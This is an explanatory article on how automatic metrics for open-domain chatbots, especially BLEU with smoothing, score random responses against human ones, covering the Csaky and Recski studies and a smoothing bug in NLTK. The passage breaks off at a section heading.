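# How automatic metrics for open-domain dialogue score random and human responses

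## What it means to score a chatbot's response automatically

A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that converses with people. Its developers need to know how good its responses are. Asking people to judge them takes time and money, so developers often use an automatic metric instead, which is a program that takes a response, sometimes with other text, and returns a number. One way to check a metric is to score responses whose rough quality is known in advance. A response that a person gave in a conversation should score high, and one picked at random from another conversation should score low. In some published experiments, the scores have come out in the wrong order. For example, *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) reports Twitter data on which some metrics scored random responses above those of trained models.

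Most of this work concerns open-domain dialogue, meaning conversation with no fixed task. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (Ni, Young and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with task-oriented dialogue, where a user might ask for an expensive Thai restaurant in Madrid and the system either finds one or does not. In the paper's open-domain example, a user remarks, "I love the grilled fish so much!" The chatbot has no task to complete here, so task completion can't be used to judge whether it responded well.

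Researchers therefore fall back on recorded human conversations. They cut a conversation off just before one speaker's turn. The turns before the cut are the context, and what the speaker said next is the ground-truth response. The chatbot receives the context and produces its own response, the candidate. Most metrics then compare the candidate with the ground-truth response, which is called the reference when used this way. The chatbot's score is the average over many contexts. Contexts are easy to obtain. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) got 6,740 of them from 1,000 conversations in DailyDialog, a collection of human-written everyday dialogues, by cutting each conversation at every possible turn.

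### One context, many good responses

The weak point of this procedure is that it relies on a single reference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with two friends planning their evening. One suggests going to see a movie. In the recorded conversation, the other replies, "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The chatbot's reply is sensible, but it means nearly the opposite of the recorded one and shares no words with it, so it scores zero on BLEU, a widely used metric of word overlap.

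Researchers call this the one-to-many problem, because one context can have many good responses, which may differ in meaning as well as wording. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. In the recorded dialogue, the operator asks when it happened, but could just as well have asked whether anyone was hurt or whether the intruder was still in the house, or promised to send someone.

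BLEU came from machine translation, where two good translations tend to share words because a French sentence largely determines what its English translation has to say. Some early chatbot work borrowed both the metric and the translation method. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 system by Ritter and colleagues that treated responding as a kind of translation, from the context into a response, and was scored with BLEU. But a context constrains what a response can say far less than a source text constrains its translation.

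Some contexts allow a wider range of replies than others. Csaky and colleagues contrast "What did you do today?", which can have many different answers, with "What color is the sky?", which has few. Recorded datasets contain little of this variety. Of the 72,000 distinct utterances in DailyDialog that receive a reply, 60,000 have only one recorded reply, presumably because most sentences appear only once in a collection of that size.

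Collecting more reference replies helps to some extent. For *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020), annotators wrote five further responses to each of about 19,000 contexts. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that a context can have many more than five relevant responses and that gathering them all would cost too much. Better chatbots do not remove the problem, because many different replies can still suit the same context. In *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* (2025), native English speakers looked at sets of five generated responses to one context and counted how many differed in meaning and how many fitted. A low score against one reference may therefore mean that the response is poor, or that it is good but differs from what the recorded speaker said.

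### What the metrics read

The metrics are easiest to sort by the text they use. Reference-based metrics compare the candidate with the reference, either by counting shared words or by turning both into vectors of numbers, called embeddings, and measuring how close the vectors are. Context-based metrics estimate how well the candidate fits the conversation that came before it. A third group uses only the candidate and measures properties such as its length or the variety of its words.

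*Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers on open-domain dialogue from 2018 onwards and found that metrics from the first and third families were by far the most common. Fourteen of the papers reported BLEU and five an embedding similarity. Nine reported Distinct, which measures how much of a chatbot's output is new wording rather than repetition. One measured coherence with the context. Seven reported perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the recorded responses. Perplexity belongs to none of the families because it describes a model and doesn't score single responses, and Liu and colleagues left it out of their study for that reason. The families also overlap, since a few trained metrics use the context, reference and candidate together.

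The text a metric uses limits what it can detect. A reference-based metric does not use the context directly, so it captures context only as far as the reference reflects it. A metric that uses only the candidate cannot distinguish a fitting response from one that belongs to another conversation, and *MPCEval* (2026) criticizes Distinct for this. Metrics that need no reference have still become more common, partly because references for dialogue are hard to write. However, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) describes comparison with references as the most common approach in text generation overall.

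### Human ratings and validity

Researchers usually test a metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings. Liu and colleagues recruited 25 volunteers from a computer science department and gave them 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each context came with five candidate responses: one chosen at random, one from each of three models, and one written by a person. The volunteers rated how reasonable each response was in its context on a scale from 1 to 5.

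A correlation coefficient measures how closely the metric and the ratings move together. It is 1 when the two rise together perfectly, around 0 when knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Researchers compute it over single responses or over whole chatbots, using each chatbot's average score. Liu and colleagues found weak correlations on Twitter and almost none on the Ubuntu chats.

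Ratings are also flawed, partly because raters in different studies answer different questions. Finch and Choi found 21 differently worded qualities in the papers they surveyed, from fluency to proactivity, and 11 of them appeared in only one paper. Raters also disagree, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, explain how this noise limits the correlation that any metric can reach. In test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a set of ratings has a reliability of 0.64, even a metric with no random error of its own cannot correlate with them above 0.8, the square root of the reliability.

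The ratings stand in for what the metric is supposed to measure, which is how appropriate a response is to its context. Nobody can measure that directly, as one can measure a person's height, a comparison that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses for the abilities of language models. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence and personality. They use the term validity for the degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% offered evidence of validity.

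A metric can be reliable without being valid. For example, one that always favoured long responses would give consistent scores, but its systematic error would make them misleading. Xiao and colleagues also stress that validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score. A count of distinct words may be good evidence that a chatbot repeats itself but useless for judging whether its responses fit the conversation.

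Besides correlation with ratings, evidence that a measure is valid can come from comparing its scores for groups that ought to differ. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, a study of a Swedish scale for how much nursing hospital patients need, predicted higher scores for basic care in a ward that took stroke patients than in a cardiac ward, where patients tend to be younger and more mobile. If the scale had not separated the two wards, its users would have had reason to doubt it. A dialogue metric can be tested in the same way by checking whether it separates human responses from random ones.

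### Random and human responses as controls

Random and human responses would count as controls in a laboratory experiment. *The controls that got out of control* (Schneider, 2025) explains that a negative control often leaves out the factor under study and should show no effect, while a positive control applies a treatment with a known effect to confirm that the experiment works. For a measure of appropriateness, the factor is the connection between response and context. A random response, drawn from the training data without regard to the context, lacks that connection but is otherwise ordinary human language, so it serves as the negative control. The human, or ground-truth, response has the connection and serves as the positive control.

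Since a person wrote the random response, it is a negative control only for appropriateness. A measure of fluency or varied wording should score it about the same as any other human response. When the ground-truth response is also the reference, a reference-based metric compares it with itself and returns a perfect score, so a fair test needs a second human response to the same context.

Averaged over many contexts, a valid measure of appropriateness should score human responses above random ones taken from unrelated conversations. A competent chatbot should score between the two, or level with the human responses if it converses as well as people do. The lower limit is firmer than the upper one. People sometimes reply carelessly, so a chatbot may deserve to score above them, and human raters can check whether it does. It is much harder to explain why a valid measure would score a competent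 chatbot below random responses.

In two studies using DailyDialog, people judged most human responses appropriate and most random ones irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues had raters check responses to 100 contexts. The raters found 95% of the original responses appropriate or very appropriate, as well as 92% of the new responses written by other people. In the study by Sai and colleagues, annotators judged 95% of 500 random responses irrelevant.

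Sai and colleagues had first left out short responses that might suit any context, which probably raised that last figure. "Thank you", for example, fits after many remarks. *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about "I don't know", which often turns up in random draws and is acceptable in many contexts. So a single case in which a metric scores a random response above a human one does not prove the metric wrong.

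Averaged over many contexts, human responses should score higher than random ones. If 5% of random responses fit their context and 5% of human responses do not, roughly as the two DailyDialog checks suggest, and the two events are independent, then in 1,000 contexts the human response should score higher about 900 times, the two should tie about 95 times, and the random response should score higher two or three times. Human responses should still have the higher average even if random responses fitted several times as often. When a metric reverses that order over a large test set, something is wrong, but the fault may not be in the formula. Schneider warns that an unexpected result from a control most often points to a flaw in the set-up, which here includes the recorded conversations.

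The check matters because researchers rank chatbots by these scores. Of the 20 papers that Finch and Choi surveyed, 17 used automatic metrics and two had no human evaluation. For text generation in general, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) counted 98 papers that used automatic metrics, and only 53 of them also included human evaluation.

A table of metric scores can mislead if it leaves out responses that ignore the context, and Liu and colleagues present one as a warning. On the Ubuntu chats, a neural model that picks from a stock of human responses scored 0.650 on an embedding similarity, and a simpler method based on matching keywords scored 0.536, each with a margin of error of 0.003. The gap is much larger than the margin of error, but the table has no random responses, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 0.650 any human sentence would have scored. On those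 chats, the same metric also showed no significant correlation with the volunteers' ratings. A useless response can also score well above zero. Sai and colleagues tested BERTScore, a newer embedding metric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found almost all of its scores above 0.75, for relevant and random responses alike.

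## The experiments that scored random and ground-truth responses beside models

Csaky and colleagues, whose Twitter results put random responses above trained models on some metrics, were mainly trying to make chatbots less dull. Chatbots of the time often answered very different remarks with the same "yes" or "I don't know". The researchers suspected the training data, so they removed part of it, trained new chatbots on the rest and compared them with one trained on all the data, using 17 automatic metrics. To see how the metrics behaved on random data, they also added two rows to their results. The RT row gives the scores of responses picked at random from the training set, and the GT row gives those of the ground-truth responses.

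### The 2019 study

The chatbots were transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Each learned from pairs of one utterance and its reply, so the only context was the previous turn. Most of the work used DailyDialog, with 71,517 pairs for training and 9,318 for testing. The researchers repeated part of it on the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, which comes from film scripts, and on Twitter posts with their replies. They considered both noisier than DailyDialog.

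To decide which pairs to remove, they measured how unpredictable the reply to each utterance was. The entropy of an utterance *s* is

H(*s*) = −Σ p(*t* | *s*) log₂ p(*t* | *s*)

where p(*t* | *s*) is the share of the occurrences of *s* that get the reply *t*, and the sum runs over all its replies. In the example on Csaky and colleagues' conference poster, "What did you do today?" gets three different replies, each a third of the time, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. "What color is the sky?" always gets "blue" and has an entropy of 0. On DailyDialog the cut-off was 1 bit, so the filter would remove the first question and keep the second. The same sum run in the other direction finds replies that follow many different utterances, such as "I don't know".

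Filtering on the utterance, the reply or both removed between 5.6% and 12.2% of the DailyDialog pairs. Two other versions of the filter first grouped similar utterances, so that "How are you?" was counted together with the same question addressed to Nancy or Steve. Csaky and colleagues applied each of the three versions in all three ways, which gave them nine models trained on filtered data to compare with the one trained on unfiltered data. For Cornell and Twitter, they used only the version without grouping.

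The 17 metrics cover all the families. Four are versions of BLEU, which count the runs of one to four words that a response shares with the reference. Three compare the word embeddings of the response with those of the reference, and a coherence score compares the response with the context. The other nine measure the length of the responses, how rare their words and word pairs are, how much they repeat each other, and how far their overall word frequencies differ from those of the ground-truth responses. These nine don't measure how well a response fits its context. The researchers computed all 17 metrics on unfiltered test data, so every model was tested on the same contexts.

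### The follow-up with books and film subtitles

Csaky and Recski, two of the three researchers, used the same two rows again in *The Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset* (2020), a study of training data. They extracted 14.8 million English utterances from Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, mostly by looking for quotation marks and treating each new paragraph as a new turn. They wanted to know whether chatbots learn more from these utterances than from OpenSubtitles, a much larger and messier collection of film subtitles.

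The researchers trained models on equal amounts of Gutenberg and OpenSubtitles data and tested them on DailyDialog and on PersonaChat, a set of conversations between paid crowdworkers. Some models were tested "zero-shot", without any training on the test dataset, while others were first trained further on it, which is called fine-tuning. A baseline had no training on Gutenberg or OpenSubtitles. Repeating this with two kinds of model gave ten models per test set. One kind was a transformer with about 50 million parameters that was given single turns, as in 2019. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters that had already been trained on web text and was given up to three previous utterances.

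Csaky and Recski posted the first version of the paper in April 2020. It covered only the transformers and included a test on Gutenberg itself. The January 2021 version added GPT-2 and six more languages: German, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, Hungarian and Portuguese. For each of the seven languages, Csaky and Recski trained one GPT-2 on Gutenberg and another on OpenSubtitles. They had no independent test data in most of these languages, so they tested the models on an equal mix of held-out text from the two sources.

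### How to read the two rows

The ground-truth (GT) row always scores exactly 1 on BLEU and the embedding metrics, because the reference is the ground-truth response itself. For the same reason, its divergence from the ground-truth word frequencies is always 0. These scores would be the same even if the metrics were useless. The GT row is informative only for metrics that don't use the reference, such as coherence, length and variety of wording. Coherence is the most interesting of these because a model can score higher than the humans.

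The RT row, which scores random responses, is informative on nearly every metric. Random responses lack only the link to the context, so they should score like ground-truth responses on any metric that ignores context. On DailyDialog in 2019, Csaky and colleagues found that random responses averaged 13.5 words and ground-truth responses 14.1, and that the two also had similar scores on entropy, divergence and the repetition measures.

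Comparing RT with a model is harder because the model's responses differ from random ones in relevance and are also usually shorter. In the seven-language experiment, the GPT-2 models averaged between 4.6 and 8.8 words per response, depending on the language and training data, while the random responses averaged between 9.6 and 15.6. A metric that favours longer responses would give the random ones an advantage unrelated to the conversation.

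Random responses also come from the training part of the dataset under test. DailyDialog's makers collected its conversations from websites for learners of English, and a random response from it has the dataset's stock phrases. A zero-shot model trained on old novels has had none of these conversations in its training data. Csaky and Recski noticed that zero-shot models on PersonaChat mostly had much lower BLEU scores than random responses, and they doubted that BLEU could show which training data was better in that case. A random response from the novels might be a fairer control for a zero-shot model, but neither study has one.

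Neither paper reports how many times the researchers drew the random responses. Both give a single average per metric. The 2019 appendix also reports how much scores varied between responses but not between draws, so there was probably only one draw.

Drawing new random responses would barely change the DailyDialog averages. The lengths of the random responses had a standard deviation of 9.78 words, so with one response for each of the 9,318 test contexts, a new draw would typically move the average length by about 0.1 words. If random coherence scores vary as much as the models' do, with a standard deviation of about 0.14, their average would typically move by about 0.0015. The averages are less stable for languages with less data. The Portuguese Gutenberg data has only 16,228 utterances, and Csaky and Recski set aside 5% of the dialogues for testing, which suggests a mixed test set of roughly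 1,400 replies. Assuming the same standard deviation, a new draw would typically move the average coherence there by about 0.004, enough to reverse some of the closest comparisons.

### What the two studies leave open

The largest gap is the lack of human ratings. Csaky and colleagues left them to future work, and the Gutenberg study also relies on automatic metrics, though it includes sample responses with comments. Without ratings, a random response that outscores a model's could mean either that the metric is wrong or that the model is so poor that its responses fit no better than random ones.

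The second possibility is plausible for models of this size. When the context advised a student to improve their grades by reflecting on their work, the unfiltered 2019 model replied, "i want to be a great singer." A metric could reasonably score this reply no higher than a random sentence. The model was at its validation-loss minimum, the point in training where it best predicts held-out replies and where training usually stops.

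Scores from different datasets also come from different stages of training. The DailyDialog table with the RT (random) and GT (ground-truth) rows shows models after 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, long after they reached their minimum validation loss. The Cornell and Twitter models had stopped at that minimum. The extra training may partly explain why random responses score lowest on DailyDialog but higher than models on Twitter. The RT row doesn't depend on any model, so it can also be compared with the DailyDialog scores from the minimum. In that comparison, two of the nine filtered models score slightly below random responses on one embedding metric and on coherence. Csaky and Recski later found that some DailyDialog test pairs also appear in the training data, which gave the 2019 models another advantage.

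Each context has only one reference, so neither study could score a second human response. Some of the ground-truth responses are also not real replies. Csaky and Recski checked 100 English pairs from Gutenberg and found four in which the supposed reply came from the same speaker and five in which the text was not conversation. OpenSubtitles is probably worse, because it doesn't mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. These errors lower the coherence of the ground-truth responses and make it easier for a model to outscore them.

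The researchers gave different explanations for the reversals. In 2019 Csaky and colleagues took them as a sign that the Cornell and Twitter data were of lower quality. In the Gutenberg study Csaky and Recski suggested that BLEU scores below those of random responses would rise with further training. Either explanation may be partly right, but ranking chatbots by these scores would still be unsafe. The second study is also not an independent replication of the first, since both used the same scoring program and a mistake in it would affect both.

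### Where the expected order held

The table shows whether random responses scored below the models and, for coherence, whether the models scored no higher than the human responses. For BLEU and the embedding metrics, only the comparison with random responses is possible. The table omits length, entropy, divergence and the repetition measures because they don't test how a response relates to its context. The entries for Cornell and Twitter give the reversals that Csaky and colleagues point out in their text. A metric family counts as reversed for a model if any version of the metric scored random responses above the model's responses.

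| Test data | Word overlap (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Coherence with the context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog, 2019, after 150 epochs | Held | Held | Held |
| Cornell, 2019 | No reversal pointed out | No reversal pointed out | Models above humans |
| Twitter, 2019 | Random above models on some versions | Random above models on some versions | No reversal pointed out |
| DailyDialog, Gutenberg study | Random above seven of ten models | Random above three of ten models | Random above two models; five models above humans |
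| PersonaChat, Gutenberg study | Random above all four zero-shot models; held for the other six | Random above three of ten models | Random above two models; five models above humans |
| Gutenberg, April 2020 version | Random above the one model tested, except on single words | Random above the model on one of three versions | Held |
| Seven languages, Gutenberg study | Random above at least one model in every language | Held except in Dutch and Italian | Random below models throughout; a model above humans in English, Spanish and Hungarian |

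## Word overlap with the reference: BLEU and its smoothing

In the two studies, BLEU ranked random responses above trained models more often than the embedding metrics or coherence did. The ranking can depend on which of the four versions of BLEU is used. On Twitter, random responses scored below all three models on BLEU-1 but above all three on BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4. This is partly because of what BLEU counts and partly because of smoothing, the points that a scoring program gives for word sequences that don't match.

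### How BLEU works

BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "I love fish" contains three 1-grams (its single words), two 2-grams or bigrams ("I love" and "love fish") and one 3-gram. Scoring programs usually treat punctuation marks as separate words, so a full stop can match too.

Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, set out the calculation. For each n, the program counts the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, *m*ₙ, and divides by the total number of n-grams in the candidate, *l*ₙ. The result is the precision:

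pₙ = *m*ₙ / *l*ₙ

BLEU clips the count of matches, so an n-gram can't match more often than it occurs in any single reference. Otherwise a chatbot could score well by repeating a common word. The documentation for NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for processing language, gives an extreme example (Lee, Li and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*). The candidate is "the the the the the the the" and one of the references is "the cat is on the mat". Only two of the candidate's seven words count as matches, because no reference contains "the" more than twice.

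The next step combines the precisions into a geometric mean, which is the Nth root of their product:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BLEU-1 uses only single words, BLEU-2 adds bigrams, and BLEU-4 uses all n-grams of up to four words. BLEU multiplies the precisions for each n-gram length, so if one is zero, the product is zero.

Precision on its own would favour very short responses. A candidate consisting only of "I" would have a perfect p₁ whenever the reference contained that word. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, which depends on the length of the reference, *r*, and of the candidate, *c*:

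BP = min(1, exp(1 − *r*/*c*))

BLEU's brevity penalty does not lower the score of a candidate at least as long as the reference. A candidate half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score, and one a third as long keeps 14%.

### A random response scored by hand

Suppose someone asks how to get to the office, and the reference is "i think you should take a taxi to work ." The random response, taken from a conversation in a restaurant, is "thank you . i will have soup ." Counting full stops as words, the reference has ten words and the random response has eight.

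The two texts share "you", "i" and a full stop. The random response has two full stops but the reference has only one, so clipping leaves three matches out of eight tokens, and p₁ is 0.375. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 10/8), or 0.78. Multiplying p₁ by this penalty gives a BLEU-1 score of 0.29 for a response that has nothing to do with taxis or work.

All of these points come from words that appear in a large share of English sentences. A good reply such as "just catch the number nine bus" would score zero, because it shares no words with the reference and doesn't end in a full stop.

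The restaurant reply scores higher than most random responses. On DailyDialog, Csaky and colleagues' random responses averaged 0.090 on BLEU-1. In the seven languages that Csaky and Recski tested, the average ranged from 0.067 in Italian and English to 0.086 in Dutch. These averages are the baseline for a chatbot's BLEU-1 score. On Twitter, the random responses scored 86% as high as the model trained on unfiltered data.

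None of the seven bigrams in the restaurant reply occurs in the reference, so p₂ is zero. p₃ and p₄ are also zero, because a longer n-gram can't match unless the bigrams inside it do. Without smoothing, the reply scores zero on BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4.

### What random responses scored

The published averages look very different from this. The table compares BLEU-1 with BLEU-4 and gives the average length of the responses in words. For the first three datasets, the models were trained on unfiltered data and taken from the point in training where they best predicted held-out replies. On DailyDialog, further training after that point more than doubled the model's BLEU scores.

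| Test data | Responses | Length | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DailyDialog | Model | 8.6 | 0.142 | 0.119 |
| DailyDialog | Random | 13.5 | 0.090 | 0.125 |
| Cornell | Model | 8.1 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
| Cornell | Random | 13.4 | 0.079 | 0.105 |
| Twitter | Model | 20.6 | 0.0519 | 0.0693 |
| Twitter | Random | 14.0 | 0.0444 | 0.0840 |
| German | Model trained on Gutenberg | 7.4 | 0.0803 | 0.0734 |
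| German | Model trained on OpenSubtitles | 6.4 | 0.0825 | 0.0769 |
| German | Random | 15.6 | 0.0723 | 0.0984 |

Random responses score lower than the models on BLEU-1 in every case, and higher on BLEU-4 in every case except Cornell. Even on Cornell, their BLEU-4 score is higher than that of one of the two models trained on filtered data (0.105 vs. 0.103). On DailyDialog, they score higher on BLEU-4 than the model trained on unfiltered data and four of the nine trained on filtered data.

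The German pattern holds in almost all of the seven languages. On BLEU-4, random responses outscored both models in every language, though in Hungarian only by 0.0849 to 0.0848. On BLEU-1, they scored below both models in every language except Dutch, where they scored between the two. The choice between BLEU-1 and BLEU-4 matters a lot in Dutch, where the random responses and both models all scored between 0.085 and 0.086 on BLEU-1, but on BLEU-4 the random responses scored 0.111 and both models 0.077.

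On PersonaChat, the zero-shot models that fell below random responses scored between 0.066 and 0.101 on BLEU-4. One of them, a transformer trained on film subtitles, scored higher on all four versions of BLEU than its counterpart trained on novels. Csaky and Recski doubted this ranking.

### Why the scores should fall as n grows

A bigram normally matches the reference only if both its words do, so a response's precision is nearly always lower for bigrams than for single words, and lower still for longer sequences. Average BLEU scores should therefore fall from BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, and fall steeply for random responses, which rarely share four consecutive words with the reference.

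Random responses scored 0.090, 0.121, 0.130 and 0.125 on the four versions of BLEU on DailyDialog, and 0.0444, 0.0751, 0.0852 and 0.0840 on Twitter. The brevity penalty can't have caused the rise, because it is the same for all four versions. Real matches can't have caused it either, except in rare cases where words repeat in an unusual order. That leaves smoothing, which must supply much of the score on the versions that include longer word sequences.

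Smoothing deals with a problem in using BLEU on single sentences. The original metric added up the matches over a whole document before dividing, and a long document would contain at least one matching run of four words. A single sentence often contains none, so its BLEU-4 score is zero however many shorter runs match, and a nearly correct translation can score the same as a useless one. A smoothing method replaces the zero match count with a small number.

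Chen and Cherry compared seven smoothing methods on translations from an annual competition. Csaky and colleagues used the fourth, which keeps a running value that starts at 1. The method goes through the values of n in order, starting with single words. Each time it finds no matches for an n, it multiplies the running value by K / ln(*c*), where *c* is the length of the candidate, and uses 1 divided by the result as the number of matches. Chen and Cherry set K to 5 after trying different values on older competition data.

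For the eight-word restaurant reply, K / ln(*c*) is 5 / 2.08, or 2.40. The missing bigrams then count as 1/2.40, or 0.42, of a match. The missing 3-grams count as 0.17 and the missing 4-grams as 0.07. The credit is smaller than one real match for any response of ordinary length, and it shrinks as n grows.

Short sentences contain few n-grams, so even a small credit gives them a high precision. Chen and Cherry used the logarithm to give shorter sentences less credit.

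In their tests, this method raised the correlation between BLEU and human judgments of single sentences translated into English from 0.165 without smoothing to 0.228. The choice of method made little difference to the ranking of whole translation systems, since all seven methods gave low scores to the sentences that needed smoothing. Nothing in those results suggests that smoothing would lift a set of irrelevant sentences above relevant ones. But in translation, smoothing fills occasional gaps, whereas most random chatbot responses probably have no run of three or four words that matches the reference.

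With Chen and Cherry's smoothing, a response with no matching bigram scores lower on BLEU-2 than on BLEU-1 at any length from two words to well beyond a normal reply. A response with a matching bigram hardly ever scores higher on BLEU-2 either. Yet the average for the random responses rose from 0.090 on BLEU-1 to 0.121 on BLEU-2. If the scoring program weighted the precisions equally, as BLEU normally does, it must have given missing n-grams more credit than Chen and Cherry's method does.

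### The bug in NLTK

A GitHub bug report describes an error of this kind in NLTK 3.5, which includes code for all seven smoothing methods. According to the report, the code for the fourth method could give missing n-grams a precision above 100%.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, hosts a copy of NLTK's BLEU code from 2020 that contains the error. For a missing n-gram, the code calculates

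*n* − 1 + 5 / ln(*c*)

and uses this number as the count of matches. There are two mistakes here. The code should have divided 1 by the value, and the value should grow by multiplication, not by adding 1 for each extra word. As a result, the credit rises with n when it should fall.

In the restaurant reply, the missing bigrams now count as 3.4 matches, the missing 3-grams as 4.4 and the missing 4-grams as 5.4. The reply contains only five 4-grams, so its 4-gram precision is 108%. For a three-word reply, which has no 4-grams, the code divides by 1 instead of 0, and the precision reaches 755%.

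NLTK fixed a bug in BLEU smoothing in version 3.6, released in April 2021, according to its changelog on GitHub (NLTK). The current code correctly takes the reciprocal, but it still halves the credit for each further missing n, whereas the method Chen and Cherry published divides it by 5 / ln(*c*). The table shows the restaurant reply's score under each rule.

| Treatment of missing n-grams | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | BLEU-4 |
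| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoothing | 0.292 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chen and Cherry's fourth method | 0.292 | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| NLTK 3.5 | 0.292 | 0.333 | 0.398 | 0.480 |
| Current NLTK | 0.292 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

On BLEU-4, the faulty code scores this irrelevant reply 16 times as high as the current code does. It can also lower a response's score for resembling the reference more closely, because it counts one matching bigram as 1 but no matching bigrams as more than 1, at any length. For example, a 14-word response that shares two non-adjacent words with the reference scores 0.18 on BLEU-2, if it is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. Another of the same length that shares three words, two of them adjacent, scores 0.13.

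Mistakes in BLEU code have also affected the positive control. In another GitHub discussion, a user of an older NLTK version compared the three-word text "a b c" with itself and got a score of 0, while "a b d" scored 0.7598 against the same reference. That score is the fourth root of the single-word precision (2/3) times the bigram precision (1/2). The code apparently left 3-grams and 4-grams out of the product, which has the same effect as counting them as perfect matches.

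Even with smoothing, a three-word response identical to its reference doesn't score exactly 1 on BLEU-4, because it has no run of four words to match. NLTK 3.5 would give it 1.66. But the ground-truth rows in both studies show exactly 1, so the researchers may have filled in these values by definition, or their program may have treated short responses separately.

### Which code produced the published scores

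Both studies used the scoring program dialog-eval, which Csaky and colleagues published on GitHub. The 2019 paper gives the smoothing method for BLEU but no software version. Because dialog-eval is written in Python, it probably used NLTK for BLEU.

It can't have used NLTK 3.5 in 2019, because that version came out in April 2020, according to NLTK's *Release Notes*. The Gutenberg study could have used that version, at least for the seven-language results of January 2021.

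The reported scores are evidence against version 3.5. Under its formula, a 14-word response with two matching words, no matching bigram and no brevity penalty would score 0.143, 0.178, 0.218 and 0.260 on BLEU-1 through BLEU-4. Scores for nearly any random response would also rise at every step. In the 2019 study, however, the average for random responses fell slightly from BLEU-3 to BLEU-4 on all three datasets. The Gutenberg study shows the same drop on DailyDialog, with scores of 0.086, 0.117, 0.127 and 0.122. Both studies probably used the same formula, and it was not the one in version 3.5.

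An older release is more likely. In a bug report titled *ZeroDivisionError when computing bleu_score*, betterenvi posted an error message from NLTK 3.2.5 that includes a line of the smoothing code. The line calculates *n* − 1 + 5 / ln(*c*), as version 3.5 does, but the message doesn't show how the next line turned that value into a precision.

The older code may have used 1 divided by this value as the precision itself, without dividing by the number of n-grams in the response. The same 14-word response would then score 0.143, 0.222, 0.233 and 0.226 on BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. These scores jump at BLEU-2, rise a little at BLEU-3 and dip at BLEU-4, as the published averages do. An early BLEU script by the GitHub user alvations leaves out the same division in its version of the fourth method, so the mistake is plausible.

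This is still an inference from the pattern of four averages, and confirming it would require running dialog-eval with the NLTK version of the time. The evidence that some error inflated the scores is much stronger, because neither unsmoothed BLEU nor Chen and Cherry's method could have produced averages that rise from BLEU-1 to BLEU-2.

One-word replies are a further uncertainty, because the fourth method divides by the logarithm of the reply's length, which is zero for a single word. Older versions of NLTK, including the one betterenvi used, stopped with an error on such replies. Another GitHub user with the same problem switched to the first or second method. A program that scores thousands of conversations must handle these replies somehow, perhaps by giving them zero, and the choice affects the score of a chatbot that often answers with one word.

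### How length affects the scores

The random responses also differ from the models' responses in length, which affects BLEU. The brevity penalty lowers the scores of short responses, while smoothing tends to raise them, because the credit for missing n-grams is divided by a smaller number of n-grams. The logarithm in Chen and Cherry's method reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. With their method, an eight-word response with no matching bigrams gets a bigram precision of 0.059, and a 20-word response gets 0.032. In NLTK 3.5, the figures are 0.49 and 0.14.

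The brevity penalty usually has the larger effect when a response is much shorter than the reference. The German references averaged 15.0 words, and the two models' responses averaged only 7.4 and 6.4. If every response and reference had exactly the average length, the penalty would reduce the models' scores to 36% and 26% of their original values and leave the random responses' scores unchanged. The models still scored higher than random on BLEU-1, so a larger share of their words must have matched the reference.

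BLEU-4 gives that advantage less weight. It takes the fourth root of the product of four precisions, only one of which is for single words, and then multiplies the result by the brevity penalty. For a response with no matching bigrams, doubling the number of matching words doubles BLEU-1 but raises BLEU-4 by only 19%, while halving the brevity penalty halves both scores. BLEU-4 therefore depends more on the length of such responses than on which words they contain.

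This could put long random responses above short relevant ones even in a program without bugs. As a rough check, if we again assume that all the German responses have the average length, and that none has a matching bigram, Chen and Cherry's method would give the random responses about 0.030 on BLEU-4 and the models 0.018 and 0.015. All three scores are far below the published ones, but the order is the same. But real lengths vary widely, and many random responses are shorter than their references, so the true gap would probably be smaller and might reverse.

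On Twitter, the model's responses were longer than the references, at 20.6 words against 14.0, so the brevity penalty can have lowered few of their scores by much. But a longer response needs more matches to reach the same precision, so their length still hurt their scores. The same rough calculation gives 0.027 for random responses and 0.025 for the model, a difference too small to show which would actually score higher.

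### How much of the anomaly is due to BLEU itself

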